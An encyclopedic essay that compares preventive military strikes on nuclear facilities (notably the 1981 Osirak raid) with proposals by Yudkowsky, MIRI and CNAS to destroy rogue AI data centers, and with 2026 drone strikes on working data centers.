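# Military strikes on weapons facilities as a precedent for destroying rogue data centers

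## What a preventive strike is, and what a data center is

Since 1981, states have bombed nuclear facilities in other countries several times to keep those countries from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, wrote in *TIME* magazine that states enforcing a ban on large AI training runs should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A rogue data center, in this sense, is one used for AI development that an international agreement forbids, even if the host country has not joined it, though no such agreement exists.

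Strikes on nuclear sites may help show whether force could stop forbidden AI development, because both nuclear and AI projects need expensive, specialized facilities that few states can build. The comparison is limited because the nuclear strikes differ considerably from one another, and because an AI project produces a computer file, which is easier to move than any bomb material. Drone strikes since March 2026 on working data centers in the Persian Gulf, Ukraine and Russia provide more direct evidence, though none of the attackers was enforcing a limit on AI.

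### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later, made when the other side is neither attacking nor about to attack. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad, is the usual example. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack Israel, but the Israeli government feared that the reactor would eventually let Saddam Hussein build a bomb.

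A pre-emptive strike is an attack meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. The standard example, and almost the only clear one of the past century, is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attacker, by contrast, strikes because it has decided that fighting now is better than fighting some years later.

Governments often blur the difference between pre-emption and prevention, and they have a reason to. In a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, the strategist Colin Gray drew a sharp line between the two because officials and many analysts had confused pre-emption, which is not controversial, with prevention, which is. According to Noon Post's *Preemption and Prevention*, for example, Israel first insisted that Egypt had started the fighting in 1967, later called its own attack a "preventive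 strike", and then justified the Osirak raid as pre-emptive. By the usual definitions, the 1967 attack was pre-emptive and the Osirak raid was preventive.

The label changes what the attacker has to justify. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, which draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone, bases the distinction on imminence: a state need not wait for an attack that is about to happen, but a state that fears an attack years away usually has other means of dealing with it, which counts heavily against using force. By this test, a strike on a rogue data center would be preventive, because training a model is not an attack and any harm the model might do lies some way in the future. Supporters of such a strike could reply that the other means have already been exhausted once a state builds a data center in defiance of an agreement. That reply is stronger if the agreement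 has wide support and weaker if the host country never joined it.

A preventive strike also requires harder predictions than a pre-emptive one. Leaders have to forecast forces that do not yet exist, rather than judge what an enemy means to do with forces it already has. This is somewhat easier for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs a roughly known quantity of material, but nobody has a comparable figure for when an AI model becomes dangerous.

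Not all the attacks of 2026 were preventive. President Trump has said that one of the major reasons for going to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 was to deny it the ability to develop nuclear weapons, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). That is a preventive aim, but the strikes on data centers had other purposes. When drones hit the Russian technology company Yandex in October, Ukraine's President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attack, but he spoke of responding "in mirror-like fashion" to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, as The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reported. Such retaliation between countries already at war is good evidence of what explosives do to a data center, but much weaker evidence of how a country at peace would respond to a strike that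 enforces a treaty.

### Two routes to a bomb

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, whose atoms split in the explosion. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes two ways to get it, which are making plutonium-239 in a reactor and enriching uranium until it contains enough of the isotope uranium-235.

The plutonium route begins with uranium fuel in a reactor. The chain reaction releases neutrons, and uranium-238 atoms that capture them become plutonium-239 through a series of further reactions. To extract the plutonium from the used fuel rods, which are highly radioactive, operators dissolve them in nitric acid at a reprocessing plant, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) explains. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) in Washington warned in a 2004 report that small,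 covert reprocessing plants had become far easier to build than experts had supposed 25 years earlier.

The reactor is harder to shrink or divide. Its fuel must sit together in one core to sustain a chain reaction, and the core needs heavy shielding and a steady flow of coolant. A reactor that can make a useful amount of plutonium therefore tends to be a single large building, and without it the state cannot produce the plutonium. Osirak and the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar were both targets of this type.

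Uranium enrichment once had the same weakness on a far larger scale. R. Scott Kemp has described the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. It employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The gas centrifuge made much smaller plants possible. A centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that spins uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall and the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many in a chain, each feeding the next. In the passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria,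 run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Iran's main plant at Natanz is much bigger, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit.

Since the machines are small and numerous, their owner can also split them up. NPEC pointed out that centrifuges allow a state to distribute and hide enrichment among a number of sites, which the older barrier method did not permit. A centrifuge program can be both dispersed, the specialists' term for spread out in this way, and hardened, meaning built to survive attack through depth, rock, concrete or active defenses.

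Sites with centrifuges are also hard to judge from outside, because the same machines serve peaceful and military ends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* defines low-enriched uranium, which fuels power stations, as having less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as having 20% or more. Weapons usually need about 90%, and Iran had reached 60%.

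### What an AI data center consists of

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that work for users elsewhere. The essential parts of an AI data center are accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that carry out the enormous number of multiplications an AI model requires. Operators mount several accelerators in each server and stack the servers in racks, which fill entire halls. A very fast network links the chips, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory and the chips have to exchange partial results constantly. The site also needs a lot of electricity, hundreds of megawatts for the largest, and equipment to lower the voltage and provide backup power. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which chilled air or liquid carries away. A data center's processing capacity is usually called compute.

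Most data centers do more ordinary work. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (October 2026) that the term covers both facilities for everyday cloud services and those purpose-built for AI, and that two of the Yandex sites hit that month do both. Yandex's site at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, held two of the three supercomputers that the company used to develop its AI model, YandexGPT. After the strike there, The Free Press Journal reported problems with the websites of Russian Railways, a books portal and a football club. A centrifuge hall is similar in that it can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but a data center can run everyday services and AI work within the same hour.

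Today's AI data centers, though, are closer in size and visibility to a reactor than to a roomful of centrifuges. Martin gives a historical average of about 100,000 square feet for data centers in general and adds that those for the most advanced AI can be far larger. The developers of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates first planned it at ten square miles, though that plan is now reportedly under review. Most AI data centers stand above ground, cannot move, and are slow and expensive to replace. Companies build them this way at present, when speed and cost matter most to them. An accelerator is small, and an owner doesn't have to put 100,000 of them in one place, although a fast network is easier to provide when they are close together.

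The effect of a strike also depends on whether the accelerators are training a model or running one. Training makes a model, starting from a large set of numbers with arbitrary values. The accelerators run a batch of text through the model, and the training program measures the error in the model's prediction of each next word. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After weeks or months and trillions of words, these numbers, called the model weights, encode what the model has learned. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights to answer new questions without changing them. A single running copy needs a small fraction of the accelerators that trained it, and copies can run in many places at once.

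Training a model has become less distinct from running it. In a later stage of training, known as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing in this stage is running the model to produce the attempts, and that part can tolerate slower links between machines. A ban on large training runs would need a rule for counting this computing.

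A model's weights are a file that their owner can copy, and even those of a very large model fit on a few ordinary storage drives. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training so they can resume after a breakdown. A strike before training begins would take away the compute. A strike during training would interrupt it, but an owner with a saved copy elsewhere could resume if it could get other accelerators. A strike after training would remove one place to run the model, but any copies elsewhere would survive. Enriched uranium is a partial parallel, because material moved out of a plant before a strike also survives. But uranium can't be copied, and whoever takes it has to hide something heavy and radioactive.

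### The strikes

The main outside source on the damage in Iran is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-backed body that inspects nuclear sites, which has had to judge largely from a distance. UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the damage likely "very significant" while still asking for access to the bombed sites. In 2026 the agency confirmed physical damage at Natanz, according to Israel National News, although Iran had barred its inspectors from the damaged sites since the previous summer. The reported July 2026 strike on a data center in Bahrain is based on an Iranian announcement, which TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) relayed as a claim. For the attack on the data center in Sasovo, Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data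 hub* (2026) gives Yandex's own account, which did not describe the extent of the damage.

| Date | Attacker | Target | State of the site | Immediate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Under construction, not yet operating | Destruction of the reactor |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Near completion, not yet operating | Destruction of the reactor building |
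| June 2025 | Israel, United States | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Working sites, partly underground | Damage likely "very significant" (Grossi) |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States, Israel | Iranian nuclear sites, including Natanz | Damaged in 2025, no sign of repair | Further damage at Natanz |
| March 2026 | Iran | Three Amazon data centers: two in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Operating | Structural and water damage, loss of power |
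| July 2026 | Iran, by its own claim | Amazon data center, Bahrain | Not known | Destruction, by Iran's claim only |
| September–October 2026 | Russia | Ukrainian data centers and telecoms, some in central Kyiv | Operating | Shutdown of some sites; brief internet loss for 100,000 households after one attack |
| 8 October 2026 | Ukraine | Yandex data center, Sasovo | Operating | Fire, halt in operations |
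| 9 October 2026 | Ukraine | Yandex data center, Kaluga region | Operating | Several modules out of action |
| By 11 October 2026 | Ukraine | A third Yandex data center | Operating | Site out of action |
| Mid-October 2026 | Ukraine | Sberbank data center, Russia | Under construction | Hit; extent of damage not known |

Whether force could stop a rogue data center depends on five questions. The first is whether the attacker can identify the target, since a data center that trains a forbidden model may look from outside like one that processes railway ticket sales. The second is whether the attacker can destroy it if the owner has hardened or dispersed it. The third is how long the owner would take to rebuild the program (reconstitution). *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, held that a government's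 ability to organize a long and complex project may matter more to its success than technical obstacles do, and bombing a building may leave that ability intact. The fourth is whether the conflict would widen. On 22 June 2025, hours after American aircraft had bombed Iran, Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, warned the Security Council that violence and destruction "could reach unthinkable levels" if diplomacy failed. The fifth is whether the strike is lawful when the state that hosts the data center has attacked no one and may never have signed the agreement it is accused of breaking.

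## Who has proposed force against data centers

Yudkowsky's article appeared in *TIME* on 29 March 2023, a week after an open letter asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He thought six months was far too short. He estimated that researchers might need 30 years or more to learn how to make a superhuman AI safe, and argued that they could not learn by trial and error because the first failure would kill everyone. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs.

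He asked governments to shut down the large GPU clusters and limit the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train a model. The limit would fall over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. To keep developers from moving abroad, states would immediately make multinational agreements and track every GPU sold. Finally, if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", he wrote. They should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

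Under this plan, building a cluster is enough to justify a strike, even if nobody has trained anything on it. Striking that early would destroy the accelerators before there were any new weights to copy, but the attacker would be guessing at the owner's plans. A half-built AI data center looks much the same whether its owner means to train a new model or run an old one.

The airstrike sentence drew much of the attention, and the article came up at a White House press briefing. Some readers objected that bombing a country that had never signed an agreement could not count as enforcing it. Others replied that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and that smaller countries would probably give way once the major powers had agreed. Defenders of the article also cited Osirak and Al Kibar as strikes that had not led to war. One reader answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked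 a country without nuclear weapons. Another reader took "rogue" to mean a terrorist group or a reckless company, but even a company's data center is on some state's territory.

Yudkowsky has since clarified that he meant force used by states to uphold an international agreement, and that he opposes violence by individuals against AI companies or their staff. Individual sabotage would also not achieve his goal, because he wants all developers to stop, and destroying one company's building would leave the others at work.

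### The 2025 book and its draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, so his proposals and MIRI's come from the same line of thought.

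*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's companion website, spells out the enforcement. The treaty would allow an unmonitored cluster to hold up to 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators or the equivalent in other chips, twice the number described as clearly safe in the book. Owners of larger clusters would have to accept supervision, and only treaty members could own them. In the members' eyes, a country that refused to join would have no right to a kind of computer that thousands of companies now use.

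Under the treaty, members would also assume that any unauthorized AI development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. They would not have to prove a motive, which is hard to do from outside a facility. As a result, a state could face military action for training a large model without permission, even if the model was meant for something like translation.

The commentary calls narrowly targeted airstrikes a last resort, for use after all other diplomacy has failed. Most arms-control treaties leave such a threat unsaid, but the commentary argues for stating it openly because some leaders may come to believe that superintelligence would benefit their country. It argues that a warning about extinction would not move these leaders, but the threat of losing the data center might.

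### Enforcement in the MIRI draft agreement

That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. The team reasoned that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

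The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion calculations, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need no approval. These limits are low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper one to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

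The limit of 16 H100s appears here too, and is meant to make a secret training run impractically slow. At full speed, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and real training seldom gets much more than half of full speed. The limit is therefore a good guard against the forbidden runs, but it does little to prevent unapproved runs of moderate size, since the same chips could pass 10²² FLOP in a week or two.

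To check that members comply, the coalition would first have to find the world's existing AI chips. Intelligence services and police would trace them through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and owners would move the larger clusters into monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, without restrictions on research, a dangerous training run would eventually fit on consumer computers and would not need a data center that could be bombed.

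If one member suspected another of a violation, it could demand an explanation, due within five days. The governing council could then call a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. A confirmed violation could bring closer monitoring, surrender of the chips or sanctions. The council could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips and military attacks to destroy them.

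States are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking such actions. However, the draft waives this order in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily become the norm, since the case for the agreement is that AI may advance too fast for ordinary diplomacy. A state that found a large forbidden training run already under way could reasonably claim that it could not wait for sanctions to work.

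An attacking state would have to name its target publicly, say what would make it stop, and stop once the danger was over. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. It would have to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose condition when one data center can serve both AI developers and a railway.

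A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block it. But any member with "credible evidence" may take a Protective Action without a prior vote, and the council reviews the matter afterwards. Surprisingly, this would make it harder, on paper, to send inspectors to a data center than to send aircraft. Protective Actions probably skip the vote so that members can act quickly, but this would also let a government strike based on its own reading of its own intelligence.

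The review after a strike is also weaker in this version. If the United States or China carried out the strike, that country would hold one of the two seats on the council reviewing it. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a 15-member council that decides by majority, so the other members could outvote an attacker.

Members could also strike countries that never joined the agreement or that left it. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and the remaining members could still attack if they found evidence of work on superintelligence. The premise, given in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that a superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised this.

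Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defense under the UN Charter and describe the attacks as possibly "pre-emptive". By the usual definitions the attacks would be preventive, because the draft requires AI development, not an attack, to be under way or imminent. The paper cites as precedents sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 bombing of Iran, and the American and British air campaign against Iraq in 1998. In each case, the target was weaker than the countries acting against it.

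No government has adopted the plan, and its authors concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Stokes and the CNAS report

A different proposal came from Washington's foreign-policy establishment. Jacob Stokes, who served on the national security staff under President Obama, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He considers what the United States should do if China is about to be the first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.

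CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, is more restrained than the headlines about it. It assumes, without predicting, that AGI is near or already here. Its nine recommendations include running a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might act to block a Chinese AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI. The executive summary contains no mention of airstrikes.

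Strikes come later in the report, as the last in a series of options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage in which Stokes suggests sabotage by infiltrators or hackers and says he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls the next option, missiles and bombs, "the most dangerous". According to press accounts of the report, he includes preventive strikes, made before China has AGI, and says that planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war between the two countries.

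A week later, at an online event in early September, Stokes said that US agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this with the early nuclear age, when policymakers had to learn the science of the weapons before they could make policy about them. His proposal goes further than the scenario exercise because it would give intelligence agencies something to start collecting. He was still asking the government to prepare for a decision, and he did not urge it to bomb anything now.

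Much of the coverage lost that difference. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider" in the headline, but TechRadar's headline described Stokes as telling the United States to bomb data centers. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also warned that CNAS's ideas might become policy because CNAS has long supplied officials to American administrations. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought it would be the height of recklessness to bomb data centers because of how China might use them in the future.

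Two of the report's own findings weaken the case for a strike. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn it into wealth or military power and might fail. If so, being second would be a setback the United States could survive, and war with a nuclear power would be a poor way to avoid it. CNAS also acknowledges that AGI may arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing. There might then be no clear moment when China was "on the cusp" and a president had to decide.

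### Enforcing a ban and winning a race

The proposals differ most in whose data centers would remain standing afterwards.

| Proposal | Who would strike | Whom | Trigger | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in *TIME*, 2023 | States that support the ban | A country outside the agreement | Intelligence that it is building a GPU cluster | The agreement, which the target has not joined |
| Treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Any member | Any state or group, member or not | Credible evidence of forbidden AI work, under way or imminent | The treaty; later review by a council of 15 |
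| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Any member | Any state or group, member or not | The same | The agreement; later review by a council that begins with the United States and China |
| Stokes and CNAS, as an option to study | United States | China | China has AGI, or is close to it, first | The US government's own |

Yudkowsky and MIRI want nobody to build superintelligence. Stokes asks how the United States could keep China from reaching AGI first while American companies continue to develop it. The two aims are close to opposites, but in the extreme case both require destroying a data center in a country that has attacked no one. Much of the preparation would also be the same, since either attacker would need to know what was happening inside the building.

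Other governments could judge the motive for a strike only by what the attacker did with its own chips. A country enforcing a ban would have put its own large clusters under inspection and stopped its own large training runs. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that China must be able to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. American companies are now training the world's largest models, so an American strike on a Chinese data center would look like an attempt to stay ahead, whatever its justification.

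The two aims also leave the target with different choices. Under the MIRI draft, a state could avoid attack by giving up its chips or letting the coalition confirm that the work had stopped, and it would know that its rivals were under the same limits. In a race, China could be safe from attack only by remaining behind. The same reasoning could be used against the United States, and TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers. If being first to AGI is a reason to attack, the country in the lead has the most to fear, and that is currently the United States. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory put forward in 2025, this symmetry creates stability because rivals who can sabotage each other's projects will hold each other back.

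The aims may conflict in practice. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former enemies who faced a common threat. China would have to be a founding member, with a veto over inspections. American plans to bomb Chinese data centers would make it harder to persuade China to join, and China might reasonably suspect that a ban was a pretext for carrying out those plans.

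## What the 1981 strike on Osirak did to Iraq's program

Researchers who have used Iraqi sources are much less sure that the Osirak raid worked than the many officials who have treated it as proof that a single air raid can stop a nuclear program. Some of these researchers think the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Defenders of Yudkowsky's article cited Osirak because it had not led to war.

### The reactor France sold to Iraq

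Iraq began talks with France about a reactor around the end of 1974. It first wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor of its Osiris type, named Osirak after Osiris and Iraq, along with a much smaller one. Laboratories use such reactors to test how materials stand up to radiation. The reactors make plutonium slowly, partly because few neutrons are left over for the uranium-238 to capture.

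Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said publicly in September 1975 that buying the reactor was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. But by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that no nuclear material goes to weapons. French technicians would also work at the reactor every day, and Iraq had agreed to let them inspect it until 1989.

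The weak point was the fuel, because France had originally agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93%, which is good enough for a bomb. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to only 7%, too little for the core of a weapon. France tried to switch, but Iraq refused, and Caramel was not yet on the market. In 1980 France therefore sent about 12 kilograms of the 93% fuel, barely enough for one bomb. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021) reports that American diplomatic and CIA cables released that year suggest the European builders had nonetheless quietly contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions before the raid.

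### The raids of 1980 and 1981

Israel tried diplomacy and covert action for seven years before the raid, according to Peter Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), a study for a US Air Force institute. In April 1979, Israeli agents bombed parts of the reactor core that were awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer. The explosion damaged the parts but did not destroy them, and France went ahead with the project.

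Iran bombed the site before Israel did. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian jets attacked the research center outside Baghdad that housed the reactor. The pilots spared the reactor because Iranian commanders feared that it already held fuel and that a hit would spread radioactive material. According to Jeffrey Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025), the CIA assessed that "only secondary buildings" were damaged. Most of the foreign technicians left, and some returned in February 1981 to make repairs.

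The raid did little damage, but it gave Iraq an excuse to keep IAEA inspectors out for a few months, because Iraq could say the damaged building was unsafe. A few French technicians had stayed, and the agency later accounted for all the fuel.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence. Iraq had fought in the Arab coalitions against Israel in 1967 and 1973, and Begin did not believe the threat of retaliation would restrain Saddam. His advisers disagreed about the urgency. Begin planned for a worst case in which Iraq needed one or two years to produce the material for a weapon, while the head of Israeli military intelligence thought it would need five to ten and wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution.

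The reactor's start-up date gave Begin a deadline. He argued that bombing it once it was running could spread lethal radioactivity over Baghdad, and his government claimed afterwards that start-up had been less than a month away. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, disputed the danger to the city. Begin also faced an election three weeks after the raid. Acting to meet such a deadline can mean missing a better option, since waiting sometimes brings one. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists a change of regime and pressure from the world powers among the possibilities.

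On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed the reactor in under two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel lost no aircraft. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and Iraq did not immediately retaliate. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared the raid a precedent for future Israeli governments, and this policy became known as the Begin Doctrine.

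The bombs destroyed the larger reactor and an experimental hall beneath it. The French uranium and Iraq's nuclear scientists survived, as did the heat exchangers, pumps and generators, which Iraq later planned to reuse in another reactor.

### The claim that it worked

Former Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Barak estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. Ford estimates a delay of at least five to ten years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the American job in that war easier. President Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing".

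Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, made the argument more carefully. He accepted that the raid only set the program back, but he thought the delay was just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb during the war with Iran and the Gulf War, after which sanctions and UN inspections prevented him from building one.

The bombs wrecked the reactor, and Iraq had no nuclear weapon in 1991. The dispute is about whether Iraq would have had one by then if Israel had left the reactor alone.

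### Reiter's case against it

Reiter, a political scientist, first considered how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The most compact bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq may not have been able to build it. The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kilograms at each estimated rate, if inspectors had noticed nothing.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
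|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq (1979) | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett (2004) | 25 kg | Under 3 months |

Reiter considers Tamsett's defense of the raid the best argued. At the other extreme, the US Congressional Research Service thought in 1981 that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. The CIA added that Iraq could raise its output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with uranium, but it strongly believed that the IAEA or the French would notice.

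Even at the CIA's rate, a reactor that started up in 1982 could have produced 5 kilograms of plutonium before 1990, so Reiter's case depends mainly on whether Iraq could have made it in secret.

Reiter thinks Iraq could not have used the reactor to make enough plutonium for a weapon. Making enough for one would have meant moving heavy, highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in view of French technicians and probably of cameras. It would also have used far more fuel than research does, and France supplied the fuel. Once France noticed, it could have ended plutonium production by stopping deliveries. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, checked Reiter's footnotes and agreed with him.

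Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics had less faith in inspection. They argued that Iraq might shut the inspectors out, as it had in 1980, or blind the cameras by imposing a wartime blackout. It might also do the work between inspections, which would have been at least two weeks apart. Reiter answers that the reactor could not run without its foreign technicians, who would have been there constantly.

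This answer depends on France's resolve, and France had already shipped weapons-grade fuel that it would have preferred to keep. Reiter points out that France declined to rebuild the reactor after the raid even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay, so it evidently cared about more than the revenue. But France made that choice after the bombing and under a new president, François Mitterrand, so it is weak evidence of what France would have done if the reactor had been working and Iraq had still been paying.

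Iraq could also have built a bomb more quickly by taking the French uranium fuel and using it directly. The theft would have been obvious and would have yielded one weapon at most, but the raid left this option open because the fuel survived. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to build a single bomb and planned to use that fuel.

### Iraq's program after the raid

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom his government had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition. Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that its goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar eventually ran the program.

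Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. He takes these figures from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. In History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Ford cites a higher estimate by Hamza of 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years, while the Modern War Institute reports only a tenfold increase in staff and money. Hamza's reliability is also disputed. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with him, came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. In all these accounts the program grew several times over, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

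Iraq also hid the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT, so that IAEA inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq's scientists worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse industrial sites. Hamza later said that Israel had relieved Saddam of his problems with the treaty by destroying the reactor.

With no reactor and no French help to rebuild one, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. It tried several methods at once, including centrifuges and electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to separate heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar thought the plant would yield enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated two bombs by 1995 and enough uranium for three a year by 1997.

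Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, is the most detailed study of the Iraqi side. She describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields). She concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

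In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, she writes that Iraq intended Osirak to train its scientists, not to make plutonium for weapons. The training would prepare them in case Iraq later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not visit.

Reiter's account differs slightly. Relying on Hamza, he says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, and he thinks it goes too far to say the whole program began with the raid. Both accounts could be right if Saddam gave the order but had no organized program to carry it out. The difference still matters, because the more determined Saddam already was in 1981, the less the raid can have added to his determination.

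### Whether the raid saved time

The raid delayed an Iraqi bomb only if Iraq would have built one sooner without it. Jafar and Albright estimate that the program that followed the raid would have had enough uranium for a bomb by about 1993 to 1995 if war had not interrupted it. Fields thinks a weapon was very possible by the middle or late 1990s. Pollack's argument holds only if Iraq would have had a bomb by January 1991 at the latest without the raid.

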